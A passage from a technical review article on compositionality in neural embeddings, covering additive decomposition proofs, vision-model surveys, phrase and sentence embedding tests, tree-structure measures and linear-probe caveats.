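2. In a star, exactly one point has the minority value of any given concept. Since it is alone on its side, it is the closest point there and scores exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is the lone point of some star, and by stability all the stars give the same readout. So every red object gets the same colour score, whatever its shape, and so does every blue one.
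3. The weights of a max-margin readout point along the shortest line from the lone point to the region spanned by the points on the other side. That line could in principle end at a mixture of several points. Comparing two neighbouring stars rules this out, and the line must end at the combination that differs from the lone point only in the concept concerned. Changing the colour therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, so the embeddings are sums.
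4. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged. The shape shift must therefore be perpendicular to the colour readout's weights, which are parallel to the colour shift.

The converse also holds. When the embeddings are sums with perpendicular shifts, two objects that differ only in colour are, by Pythagoras' theorem, at least as close as any mixture of red points is to any mixture of blue points. Any training set with one such pair for each concept therefore produces the same, correct readouts. A star contains these pairs. Any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 cells, just over half the grid, must contain them too, because for each concept the grid divides into 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in that concept, so at least two of the cells must come from the same pair.

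Sums without perpendicular shifts are not enough. If the cubes stay where they were but the blue ball moves to (1, 1) and the red ball to (2, 1), red still always adds (1, 0), and ball always adds (1, 1). When the red cube is left out of training, gradient descent puts the colour line at x = 1.5, halfway between the two balls, and the red cube at (1, 0) is classified as blue. Someone who knew that the embeddings were sums could still calculate the red cube's position. Uselis and colleagues show that this works in general if the training set covers the values well enough. The need for perpendicular shifts therefore comes from the training method.

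### How much depends on stability

Embeddings need not be sums for readouts to classify new combinations perfectly. In the four-point example, if the red ball is at (0.8, 0.8), readouts trained on any three of the four points classify the remaining one correctly, so transferability holds. But the embeddings are not sums, because a sum would put the red ball at (1, 1).

| Position of the red ball | Embeddings are a sum | Readouts trained without the red ball | Colour line when trained on all four |
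|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | both right | x = 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | no | both right | x = 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | no | both wrong | x = 0.2 |

The middle case fails only the stability requirement. At the proof's standard scale, a colour readout trained without the red ball gives the red ball a 65% probability of being red, while one trained without the red cube gives it 73%. Both readouts classify the ball correctly, but their confidence depends on which examples they were trained on.

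The word "requires" in the paper's title is therefore too strong if compositional generalisation means getting new cases right, as most people understand it. This also limits the support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, who based their argument on which thoughts people can have. They did not claim that a person's confidence in a thought would be the same regardless of which sentences that person had learned from.

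Stability is still desirable. Uselis and colleagues point out that without it, the boundary between two answers can pass arbitrarily close to some embeddings, and retraining can change the boundaries completely. They call exact stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. Nearly stable readouts presumably need nearly additive embeddings, but no one has yet worked out how close to additive the embeddings must be.

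### How many dimensions the grid needs

Divisibility alone sets a minimum size for the embedding: to classify every combination correctly with linear readouts, it needs at least k dimensions, one per concept. The argument is a count of regions. Choose two values of each concept, so that 2ᵏ combinations remain. Each concept then contributes one flat boundary, and the k boundaries have to divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions. In d dimensions they create at most

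C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from k. This total is less than 2ᵏ whenever d is less than k. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts need eight.

The bound doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because a hundred shades can lie in order along one line. It rises if each readout must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. Uselis and colleagues proved that the embedding then needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. For ten concepts with a hundred values each, the minimum rises from 10 to 991, more than the 512 dimensions of the smaller CLIP models.

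They also trained embeddings from scratch, without an encoder, to see how many dimensions training needs in practice. With a softmax loss like CLIP's, about k dimensions were enough. With a loss that treats every value as a separate yes-or-no question, as in the related model SigLIP, training often needed around 2k. Most of these embeddings were also close to sums, with an R² of 0.7 or more. The training put no explicit pressure on them to generalise, so embeddings can be close to additive for other reasons.

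### A survey of trained vision models

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing models match this structure. They tested more than two dozen models, ranging from about 20 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These included several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, and of DINO, which learns from images alone.

The survey needed images for nearly every combination of values, which ordinary photo collections do not provide, so it relied mainly on three controlled datasets. PUG-Animal has 39,168 rendered scenes that vary the animal, background, size and texture. The version of dSprites it used had 180,000 images of simple shapes described by six concepts, and MPI3D had 64,800 images of real objects described by seven.

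To estimate the fixed vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value. They then calculated R², the share of the variation that the sums of these vectors account for. Before this calculation, they kept only the directions used by linear probes for the concepts, since embeddings also contain unrelated information, and rescaled those directions to have equal variance, so that one large direction could not dominate the score. In a toy case whose embeddings held no information about one of two concepts, R² was 0.991 without the rescaling and 0.564 with it.

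The trained models had R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, and the random baselines had 0.12 to 0.42. The ranges overlap slightly, but every trained model beat the baseline on the same dataset. The embeddings are partly additive, with about half of their variation unexplained. In the two models examined, the unexplained variation was spread over many directions. This is evidence against the possibility illustrated by the toy case, where a middling score arises because some directions are exactly additive and others are not additive at all.

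The evidence on perpendicular shifts is harder to interpret. It comes from the absolute cosine of the angle between the directions of values from different concepts, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. The average was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. For values of the same concept, it was about 0.54 in trained models. The comparison with the untrained model shows that training brings the directions of different concepts closer to perpendicular. But an average near 0.1 isn't strong evidence of a special arrangement, because almost any two directions in a large space are close to perpendicular. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the average would be about 0.03.

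Generalisation was tested by training linear probes on 10% of the combinations and measuring their accuracy on combinations left out of training. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² also had higher probe accuracy, and the untrained network was lowest on both measures. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect.

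It also appeared on ImageNet-AO, a set of images showing unusual adjective-noun pairs, where CLIP-type models used their own text encoders as readouts. But on these images, one CLIP model had an average cosine of 0.07 between adjectives and nouns and 0.10 among nouns, so vectors were only slightly more similar within a concept than between concepts.

This correlation fits the theory but doesn't establish that additive structure causes the accuracy. Better-trained models may be better on both measures. R² is also calculated in the directions that the probes pick out, so poor probes could lower both. The accuracy is an average over separate concepts, and a model that is right 90% of the time on each of six concepts would get all six right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent. The survey did not directly measure stability, the condition that matters most in the proof.

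### Where the assumptions bite

Linear readouts are a natural assumption for CLIP, whose scores are dot products. For a network with further non-linear layers, Uselis and colleagues treat those layers as part of the encoder and apply the result to the last vector before the final linear step, so the result does not restrict earlier layers. The ciphered system described earlier could meet all three conditions, as long as it unscrambled its vectors before the readout.

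The result also concerns a single embedding for the whole input. It does not limit how much the vectors of individual words or image patches inside a transformer can change with context. A network might even need context-dependent internal vectors to produce an additive final embedding.

The proof covers only concepts with two values. The survey applied the natural extension to concepts with many values, such as the 64 backgrounds in PUG-Animal, without a proof that generalisation requires it. With more than two values, even perfectly additive embeddings don't guarantee that gradient descent will find readouts that generalise.

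The fixed encoder is a more serious limitation. In the four-point example, the hard part is explaining why an encoder that had never processed a red ball would put it at (1, 1) and not at (0.4, 0.4). The theory takes that position as given and covers only whether the readouts give the right answer there. In practice, a company trains an encoder once, on data that already lacks most combinations. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for models of how data arise: a new combination is recoverable if the inputs to each hidden variable stay within the range they covered in some combination already seen.

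Finally, the grid records which values are present but not which object each belongs to. A scene with a red cube and a blue ball has the same colours and shapes as one with a blue cube and a red ball. If the embedding is a sum of one vector for each colour and shape present, the two scenes get identical embeddings, just as "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" did. Additive structure can therefore be exactly right for single objects, but binding values to objects requires another operation, such as multiplying vectors together.

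### When training facts settle a new combination

The question of where a new combination should go has an exact answer in a simpler setting. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied networks that learn facts of the form "a stands in relation r to b". Each entity has a position, each relation is a displacement, and training tries to make

position of a + displacement of r = position of b

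for every fact. Addition is thus built into the model, but the laws connecting the relations are not.

Suppose a map has three relations, x, y and z, and one z step should equal an x step followed by a y step. The network is given the facts that x leads from the church to the bakery, y leads from the bakery to the school, and z leads from the mill to the inn, in a part of the map that no x or y step reaches. If no other fact fixes the inn's position, almost any displacement for z will fit, because the inn's position can be adjusted to match. The network can therefore fit every fact perfectly and still be wrong about where z leads from the church.

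Add the fact that z leads from the church to the school, and the law follows from arithmetic:

(church + x − bakery) + (bakery + y − school) − (church + z − school) = x + y − z

If the network has learned the facts, each bracket is zero, so x + y = z. Rydel proved more generally that if a law is consistent with the facts, the facts determine it exactly when it is a weighted sum of them, as in this example. The facts here include a few "anchors", which pull some entities towards set positions. If the law isn't such a sum, further training on the same facts cannot determine it.

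One experiment tested this in 200 artificial worlds, with networks of one, two and three layers. The networks first learned from facts that did not determine the law. Some then received one linking fact of the church-to-school kind, while identical copies continued with the old facts. After another 2,000 passes through the data, the one-, two- and three-layer networks with the linking fact got 77%, 100% and 100% of the withheld z combinations right, compared with 11%, 3% and 3% for the copies without it.

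A single fact could also join two structures that the networks had learned separately. The networks learned two small grids of nine entities with the same relations but no fact connecting them, so the position of the second grid relative to the first was arbitrary. The test consisted of 80 comparisons between the grids. Before the link was added, the average score was at most 1 out of 80. After the link and 30,000 more passes, the averages were 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0, while the copies without the link stayed below 1. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, learning the link made the network lose at least one of the 24 facts about x and y steps that it already knew, and in all but one of these runs it later recovered what it had lost.

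The word "spectral" in the title refers to the speed of learning. For a one-layer network, the error in a law that the training facts determine is a sum of terms that shrink over time t like e^(−λt/τ), where τ depends on the learning rate. Each λ measures how strongly the training facts constrain one mixture of positions and displacements. Laws that depend on weakly constrained mixtures emerge late. Among 16 laws learned together in one-layer networks, the typical time to emerge ranged from 4,000 to about 21,400 passes. With three layers, it ranged only from 1,125 to 1,400. The theory predicted nearly all of these times to within 25 passes, without being fitted to the observed results.

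Rydel thus separates two reasons a network may fail on a new combination. The facts may determine the answer but the network needs more training, or the facts may allow more than one answer. In the second case, a test measures whether the network happens to give the answer the tester had in mind. For a language model trained on ordinary text, it is usually hard to tell which case applies. Rydel's worlds were additive by design and the networks were linear, so the results do not show that a transformer would find additive structure by itself.

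### Compositionality as a short description

Addition is only one way to combine parts. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) allows any combining function but takes the length of its description into account. This addresses the weakness of Montague's condition, which is that even a table of arbitrary meanings can satisfy it.

Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(Z) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs Z, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when given W. Let Z be a large collection of a network's vectors. The theory supposes that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, then turns the sentences W into vectors with a function f, and finally corrects the remaining errors. The compositionality of Z is

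C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The numerator is large when the vectors express many different things. The denominator consists of the lengths of f and of the corrections, so it is small when a simple function of the symbols reproduces the vectors accurately.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 symbols and every sentence has three. If the sentence vectors have no pattern, f must be a table with 100³ = 1,000,000 entries. If each symbol has its own vector and f joins the three, 100 entries are enough. Elmoznino and colleagues generated artificial vectors from tables with entries for single words, pairs or longer chunks. Compositionality fell as the chunks grew, because the tables got longer.

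On this view, dependence on context is a matter of degree. A transformer gives "bank" many different vectors, but it computes all of them with the same weights. If a short rule describes how context changes the vectors, they can score highly for compositionality even though they fail the test of additive decomposition. The definition therefore fits the common view that human language is largely compositional despite its idioms and shifts of meaning.

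The definition also includes cases that most people would want to exclude. A program of a few lines can scramble every sentence into a vector that looks random. Because the program is short, f is short, and the vectors count as highly compositional. Yet no linear readout trained on some of the sentences would work on the others. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of a network can use the parts, which is what the linear readout requirement was meant to ensure. Also, no method can compute K exactly, so any measurement is an estimate that depends on how well someone has compressed the vectors.

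A newer definition from the same group applies to objects such as texts, images and programs, and not to a network's vectors. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, divide an object x into parts a and b and find the best compressed model of each, written m. The amount of new compositional structure in the whole is

K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

the extra information needed to describe the model of the whole once the models of the parts are known. Suppose that two pieces of software each contain the same long block of code once. Neither piece gains anything from turning the block into a reusable function, but a programmer who joins them can shorten the total by doing so. The new function counts as compositional structure. Two unrelated programs placed side by side score zero, and so does a second batch of data that follows the same pattern as the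 first.

This definition gives high scores to almost the opposite of what Montague's formula describes, because a whole whose structure follows entirely from its parts' structure also scores zero. The score also depends on how the object is divided into parts. The 2026 paper leaves open how to choose the right division, but conjectures that an object's natural division is the one that maximises the total score.

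## Comparing phrase and sentence embeddings with their parts

Uselis and colleagues found that image embeddings are roughly half additive. Text allows a more direct comparison, because a language model can embed "red" and "ball" separately as well as "red ball". Researchers can then look for a formula that turns the first two vectors into the third. This method doesn't change the network, and it works even on commercial models that return only an embedding. Deciding what counts as a good fit is harder, because vectors can be similar for reasons that have little to do with how meanings combine.

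### Six formulas for compound words

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tried six formulas for predicting a compound's vector, ŵ, from the vectors of its two words, u and v. They used 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore", "hotdog" and "turtleneck".

- Addition: ŵ = u + v.
- Weighted addition: ŵ = αu + βv, with the same two numbers for every compound.
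- Multiplication: ŵ = u ∘ v, entry by entry.
- Dilation: ŵ = (u·u)v + (λ − 1)(u·v)u, which stretches the part of v that lies along u by a factor λ.
- Ridge regression: ŵ = M₁u + M₂v + b, where the fitting procedure penalises large entries in the matrices M₁ and M₂.
- A small neural network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, for embedding models from three companies and for BERT.

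| Formula | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Weighted addition | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Multiplication | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| Dilation | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Ridge regression | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Multiplication fails because two negative entries give a positive one, so the product loses the signs. Dilation matches addition, as expected, because it always produces a weighted sum of u and v. Ridge regression does best. One interpretation of its advantage over addition is that M₁ and M₂ can differ, so a word contributes one fixed vector as the first half of a compound and another as the second half. The decomposition is still additive, but it can distinguish "law school" from "school law".

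Nagar and colleagues were surprised that a linear formula matched or beat the neural network. The network's last hidden layer has only 128 units, so its predictions can vary along at most 128 dimensions, while OpenAI's embeddings have 3,072. The network's lower scores on those embeddings therefore do not show that composition is linear.

BERT has the highest similarity for every formula except multiplication, yet Nagar and colleagues call it the least compositional of the four. Contextual vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones can have a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first entry, although their second entries have opposite signs. A fair test therefore has to compare the predictions with chance. Nagar and colleagues measured how much the distribution of similarities for predictions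 differed from the distribution for random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Addition scored 0.82 to 0.83 for the three company models and 0.29 for BERT.

They attribute the difference partly to architecture, but the training goal could explain it equally well. The companies built their models to produce embeddings for comparison, whereas the BERT vector came from a special token at the start of the text, which BERT's training does not prepare for that use.

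The same doubt applies to a test with 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise". With Mistral's embeddings, addition fitted these slightly better than real compounds (0.862 against 0.854). Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data, but this does not follow, because the model had learned "zoo" and "dough" from its data. A simpler explanation is that the model never learned a separate meaning for "zoodough", so the word's vector can only come from its pieces.

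A test on colours and nouns makes the scores easier to interpret by comparing them with those of paraphrases. For Google and Mistral embeddings, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than "ball is red-colored" was. Only "red-colored ball" came closer. For OpenAI embeddings, the sum was not clearly closer than "ball is red-colored".

### Longer phrases and idioms

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the idea to 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with hand-marked grammar. The grammar divides each phrase x into a left part a and a right part b, which may themselves be phrases. Of the formulas they tried, the best in most cases was

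r(x) ≈ α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

where r is the model's vector, α₁ and α₂ are numbers and β is a constant vector. For BERT's start token, the weights were 12 and 20:

r(*green eggs and ham*) ≈ 12 r(*green eggs*) + 20 r(*and ham*) + β

Only the direction of the prediction counted, so the weights did not need to add up to 1.

Crowding inflates the raw scores here too. In DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the predictions for the start token had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the true vectors. To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided the average distance between the prediction and the true vector by the average distance between the prediction and the vector of a random phrase. A ratio of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means no better than chance. DeBERTa's ratio was 0.94. Presumably β pointed in the direction that all the vectors share and accounted for nearly all of the high cosine similarity.

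Other vectors fitted much better. The next table gives the ratios for vectors averaged over all the tokens of a phrase.

| Formula | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part only | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Right part only | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Left plus right | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum plus constant | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Using only the right part's embedding worked better than adding the two parts' embeddings, and in BERT it worked almost as well as the fitted formula. This has to do with how English phrases divide. In many of the most common types, such as "in | the marketplace" and "the | way", the left part is a single short word, so the right part contains most of the phrase's words. A good fit may therefore show little more than that two texts share most of their words.

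If the fit measured compositionality, it should be worse for idioms. Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, for example "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated about a thousand phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The highest correlation between these ratings and the fit was 0.19, for RoBERTa (another relative of BERT), and for several models it was close to zero. The best model had a worse fit for the idiom than for its match in only 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The raters also judged which part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning. They thought a "noble gas" was mainly a gas, but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble". The models agreed with the raters on this between 44% and 53% of the time.

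Liu and Neubig conclude that the models may not distinguish compositional phrases from non-compositional ones, but the measure could equally be flawed. On the same phrases, the fit correlated with phrase length at 0.31 to 0.45 for five of the eight kinds of vector, while the human ratings barely correlated with length (0.06).

The results for names are more encouraging. For all but one kind of vector, names were harder to predict from their parts than other phrases were. With RoBERTa, "Alexander Hamilton" was among the hardest names to predict and "Dr. Volgelstein" among the easiest, as one would expect if the network had learned something about Hamilton that neither word supplies.

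### Taking away the shared words

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, controlled for word overlap by holding it constant. They started with 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, scored 0.72. In BERT and four related models, the cosine similarity between two phrases' vectors corresponded well with the human scores, especially when each phrase's vector was the average of its word vectors.

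They then kept only the 410 pairs that consist of the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as quite similar (0.81), but "law school" and "school law" as less so (0.38). A sum of fixed word vectors ignores order, so it is the same for both phrases in every pair. The models did little better. Their correlation with the human scores often fell to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared inside sentences.

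Some of this drop could be a statistical effect, if human scores vary less among reversed pairs than in the full set. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Yu and Ettinger trained a classifier to recognise paraphrases from the two phrases' vectors, using equal numbers of paraphrases and other pairs. Accuracy was very high when the word overlap varied. They then fixed the overlap at exactly 50%, so the classifier had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". The best accuracy fell to about 60%, and most models were barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

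The models did well on a third test, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" and "color ran" closer to "dissolve". The test has only 16 comparisons, too few to control in the same way, and "horse" is presumably closer to "gallop" even without "ran". But BERT also succeeded using only the vector at "ran". The difference in that vector can only have come from the neighbouring word, which agrees with the evidence that attention carries word senses.

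These five models are old, and none was built for comparing texts. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) tested newer embeddings on whole sentences. (James Fodor is not the Fodor of the 1988 challenge.) They wrote 2,800 pairs of sentences and collected about 20 similarity ratings for each pair. In 1,065 ordinary pairs, shared words are a good guide to similarity. The other 1,735 pairs are adversarial. Many add detail without changing the main event, as when "The plane crashed in the desert" becomes "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night". Others swap the roles, so that the professor asks the student for help in one sentence and the student asks the professor in the other.

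| Method | Correlation with people, ordinary pairs | Correlation with people, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent, a transformer tuned on dictionary definitions | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Static word vectors compared role by role | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The figure is negative because the swapped sentences share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, while the sentences with added detail share fewer words and mean nearly the same. A method that tracks only word overlap therefore wrongly rates the swapped sentences as closer in meaning.

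The last row uses the same static word vectors as the first, but a parser, a program that analyses grammar, first labels who did what to whom. The method then averages the vectors within each role and compares agent with agent, verb with verb and so on. Fodor and colleagues corrected the parser's mistakes by hand, which inflates the result, but a similar method with a fully automatic parser still reached 0.61 on the adversarial pairs. Most of the information missing from the average was therefore about which words fill which roles, which is a matter of binding.

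By contrast, OpenAI's embeddings mainly reflect which words a sentence contains, at least as measured by cosine similarity. They could still encode who asked whom in a few directions that hardly affect the cosine.

### Predicting a combination left out of the fit

Additive decomposition implies that vectors estimated from some combinations of concepts should predict the vector of another combination. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested this on 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the sentences within each of the 90 combinations of labels.

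They first checked, with a method called canonical correlation analysis, that some weighted sums of the labels correlate with weighted sums of the embedding's entries. They then solved

AX = U

Each row of A uses ones and zeros to show which concepts a combination contains, the matching row of U is the combination's average embedding, and the rows of X are the unknown concept vectors. The researchers left out one combination at a time, estimated X from the other 89, and added up the vectors for the missing combination's concepts. The true embedding was among the five nearest to this sum in 59% of cases for a Sentence-BERT model, 57% for an OpenAI model and 52% for Llama 2. With shuffled labels, the figure was 4% to 5%.

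Much of this success could come from the vocabulary that goes with each label, which would make it weaker evidence for additive structure than it appears. An untrained version of BERT already had a success rate of 44%, compared with 48% after two million training steps. The untrained network has not learned what any word means, but it gives each word the same random starting vector every time, so sentences that share words like "movie" and "playing" get similar embeddings.

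Guo and colleagues conclude that additive structure increases steadily with training. But the margin between real and shuffled labels was widest at 20,000 steps, when the cosine similarities were 0.88 and 0.77, and had narrowed by the end, when the similarities were 0.95 and 0.91. They also report a decline in Sentence-BERT's last layer, where the similarity for real labels drops from 0.94 to 0.78. The similarity for shuffled labels drops more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the margin over chance is widest in that layer.

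The left-out combinations were new only to the formula. The network processed all the sentences and may have been trained on thousands like them, so the test does not show how it would handle combinations that are new to it.

A poor fit is as hard to interpret as a good one, because the formula being tested may not be the one that combines the parts. For the same OpenAI embeddings of compounds, the similarity was 0.61 with addition and 0.77 with ridge regression. A code that multiplied each word's vector by a vector for its grammatical role would be perfectly regular, but a plain sum of word vectors would still fit it badly.

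Pandey (2023), in *Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, gave each of 273 grammatical rules its own formula for combining vectors. One rule joins a determiner to a noun, another joins a subject to a predicate, and so on up the syntax tree until there is a vector for the whole sentence. Pandey trained all the formulas together on 1,250 sentences to reproduce the embeddings of five models. The error, divided by the average squared distance between two sentences' embeddings, was 0.54 to 0.77 with linear formulas and 0.50 to 0.63 with an extra layer.

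Pandey treats these numbers as the share of variation left unexplained and concludes that much of the composition is linear. However, the average squared distance between two random vectors is twice their variance, so a formula that always returned the average embedding would score about 0.5. Even the best result was no real improvement on that. The embeddings may not follow the grammar at all, but the poor results could also come from using only 1,250 sentences to fit 273 formulas with roughly a million parameters each. Pandey also points out that the models might compose sentences according to a different grammar from the Treebank's.

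### Does a phrase keep its vector?

Murty and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by testing for stable parts instead. They measure how much a phrase's vector depends on the rest of the sentence. For a phrase p in a sentence S, let v be the sum of the final-layer vectors of the words in p. Let ṽ be the same sum when the network cannot use the words outside p. Span contextual invariance is the distance between the two:

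SCI(S, p) = 1 − cosine similarity of v and ṽ

To compute ṽ, they mask the attention so that, from a chosen layer onwards, the words of the phrase can attend only to each other. Before that layer, attention works as usual. If the mask starts at the first layer, words outside the phrase have no influence on ṽ.

A network that ignored context would have an SCI of 0 for every phrase, so low values alone do not show that a network is tree-like. A tree-like network should have low values for groups of words that belong together, like "red apples", and higher values for groups like "apples are".

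To find the tree that fits a network best, Murty and colleagues look for the way of bracketing the sentence that gives the lowest total SCI. A 20-word sentence has over 1.7 billion possible binary trees but only 210 stretches of consecutive words. The search therefore computes the SCI of every stretch once and stores the values in a table, called a chart. It then works from the top down:

1. Try every place to split the sentence in two, and add the SCI values of the two parts.
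2. Keep the split with the lowest sum.
3. Split each part in the same way until only single words remain.

With some invented values, the first step for "red apples are delicious" might look like this.

| Split | SCI of left part | SCI of right part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red \| apples are delicious | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| red apples \| are delicious | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| red apples are \| delicious | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

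The search chooses the middle row, which is also the grammatical division. Because it picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, it can miss the tree with the lowest total.

### What the tree theorem guarantees

A tree-structured network g computes the vector of each phrase only from the vectors of its two parts. Its error as an imitation of the transformer is the distance between g(p) and v, added up over every phrase p in the chosen trees. Murty and colleagues proved that

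smallest possible error ≤ Σ_S min_T SCI(S, T)

where the left side allows any g and any trees, and SCI(S, T) is the total SCI of the phrases in tree T. The proof is short. Since ṽ depends only on the phrase, a large enough tree-structured network can output exactly ṽ for every phrase. The error of that network is the total SCI, and the best tree-structured network must be at least as good.

The theorem guarantees that a good tree-structured imitation exists when the total is low, but a high total does not rule one out unless ṽ is also the best single substitute for the phrase's vectors in all its contexts. Murty and colleagues found that this condition held approximately on two of their three datasets. The "large enough" network may memorise a vector for each phrase, so the theorem has the same weakness as Montague's φ, which can be any function. The theorem concerns stable parts and does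 not imply a simple formula for combining them.

The proof also requires ṽ to be free of context, which is certain only if the mask starts at the first layer. In the experiments, Murty and colleagues chose the starting layer whose trees best matched the correct ones, so they made some use of the correct trees, although the method's main attraction is that it does not need them.

### Tree-like encoders and new combinations

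Murty and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six encoder layers on three datasets: COGS, GeoQuery (questions about American geography), and a variant of PCFG SET. In each, the network turns an input into a structured output such as a logical formula. Their tree score is the average SCI of randomly drawn trees minus the SCI of the tree the search finds, so it is zero for a network that ignores context.

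The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight encoders. On COGS and the PCFG variant, the recovered trees also became more like the correct ones. As a check, the researchers added noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, the change was larger when the two words were in the same part of the tree than when they were the same distance apart but in different parts.

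The recovered trees are less impressive. English mostly branches to the right, so a rule that always splits off the first word is a good baseline. On COGS, the recovered trees scored 75.6 for agreement with the correct ones and the baseline scored 75.2. The baseline did better on the PCFG variant, with 58.1 against 46.5 for the recovered trees, and on GeoQuery, with 69.7 against 48.0. Random trees scored between 27 and 45. The encoders had clearly learned some grouping of words, but there is little evidence that they had learned the right grammar.

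The tree score helped to predict compositional generalisation. For four-layer encoders on COGS and GeoQuery, Murty and colleagues compared many checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score than with accuracy on familiar kinds of input. On the PCFG variant, accuracy on familiar inputs already predicted generalisation perfectly, so the tree score could not improve the prediction. On COGS, the tree score and accuracy both rise during training, which would produce some correlation even if they were otherwise unrelated. GeoQuery gives stronger evidence, because its four-layer encoder was the one whose tree score did not rise during training. As in the image survey, though, a correlation cannot show that the structure causes the generalisation.

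The training task also made a difference. When Murty and colleagues trained encoders on COGS and GeoQuery to fill in masked words, as BERT does, the tree score rose in only some of them and the recovered trees improved in none. Training an encoder to produce structured outputs may make it more tree-like than training it to predict words does. But GeoQuery has only 434 training sentences and COGS about 24,000, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on billions of words.

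### What a linear probe can establish

Murty and colleagues also trained a conventional probe to produce the correct tree from the encoder's vectors. On COGS, the probe's accuracy levelled off after 4,000 of the 100,000 training steps, while the trees found through SCI kept improving. The vectors therefore contained the information needed to reconstruct the tree long before they were fully organised around it.

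This problem is worse for linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) apply a known theorem about random features. If a network computes enough random non-linear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth quantity. A probe can therefore succeed on a wide network that has learned nothing. In their simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

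They propose turning the probe round. A normal probe predicts a quantity z from the embedding. Reverse predictivity is the share of the embedding's variance that a linear formula can predict from z:

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the embedding from z) / (variance of the embedding)

For example, suppose z is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and the embedding is (z, 3z²). A linear probe recovers z exactly from the first entry. But the first entry has variance ⅔ and the second has variance 2, and no linear function of z helps to predict the second. The reverse R² is therefore ⅔ ÷ 2⅔, or 25%, because most of the embedding's variance is in the entry that the probe does not use.

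In the simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary probe had an R² of about 1 on every network, while the reverse R² was about 0.2 for an untrained network and 0.78 for a trained one. The reverse R² reached 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Reading a quantity from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty discourages it.

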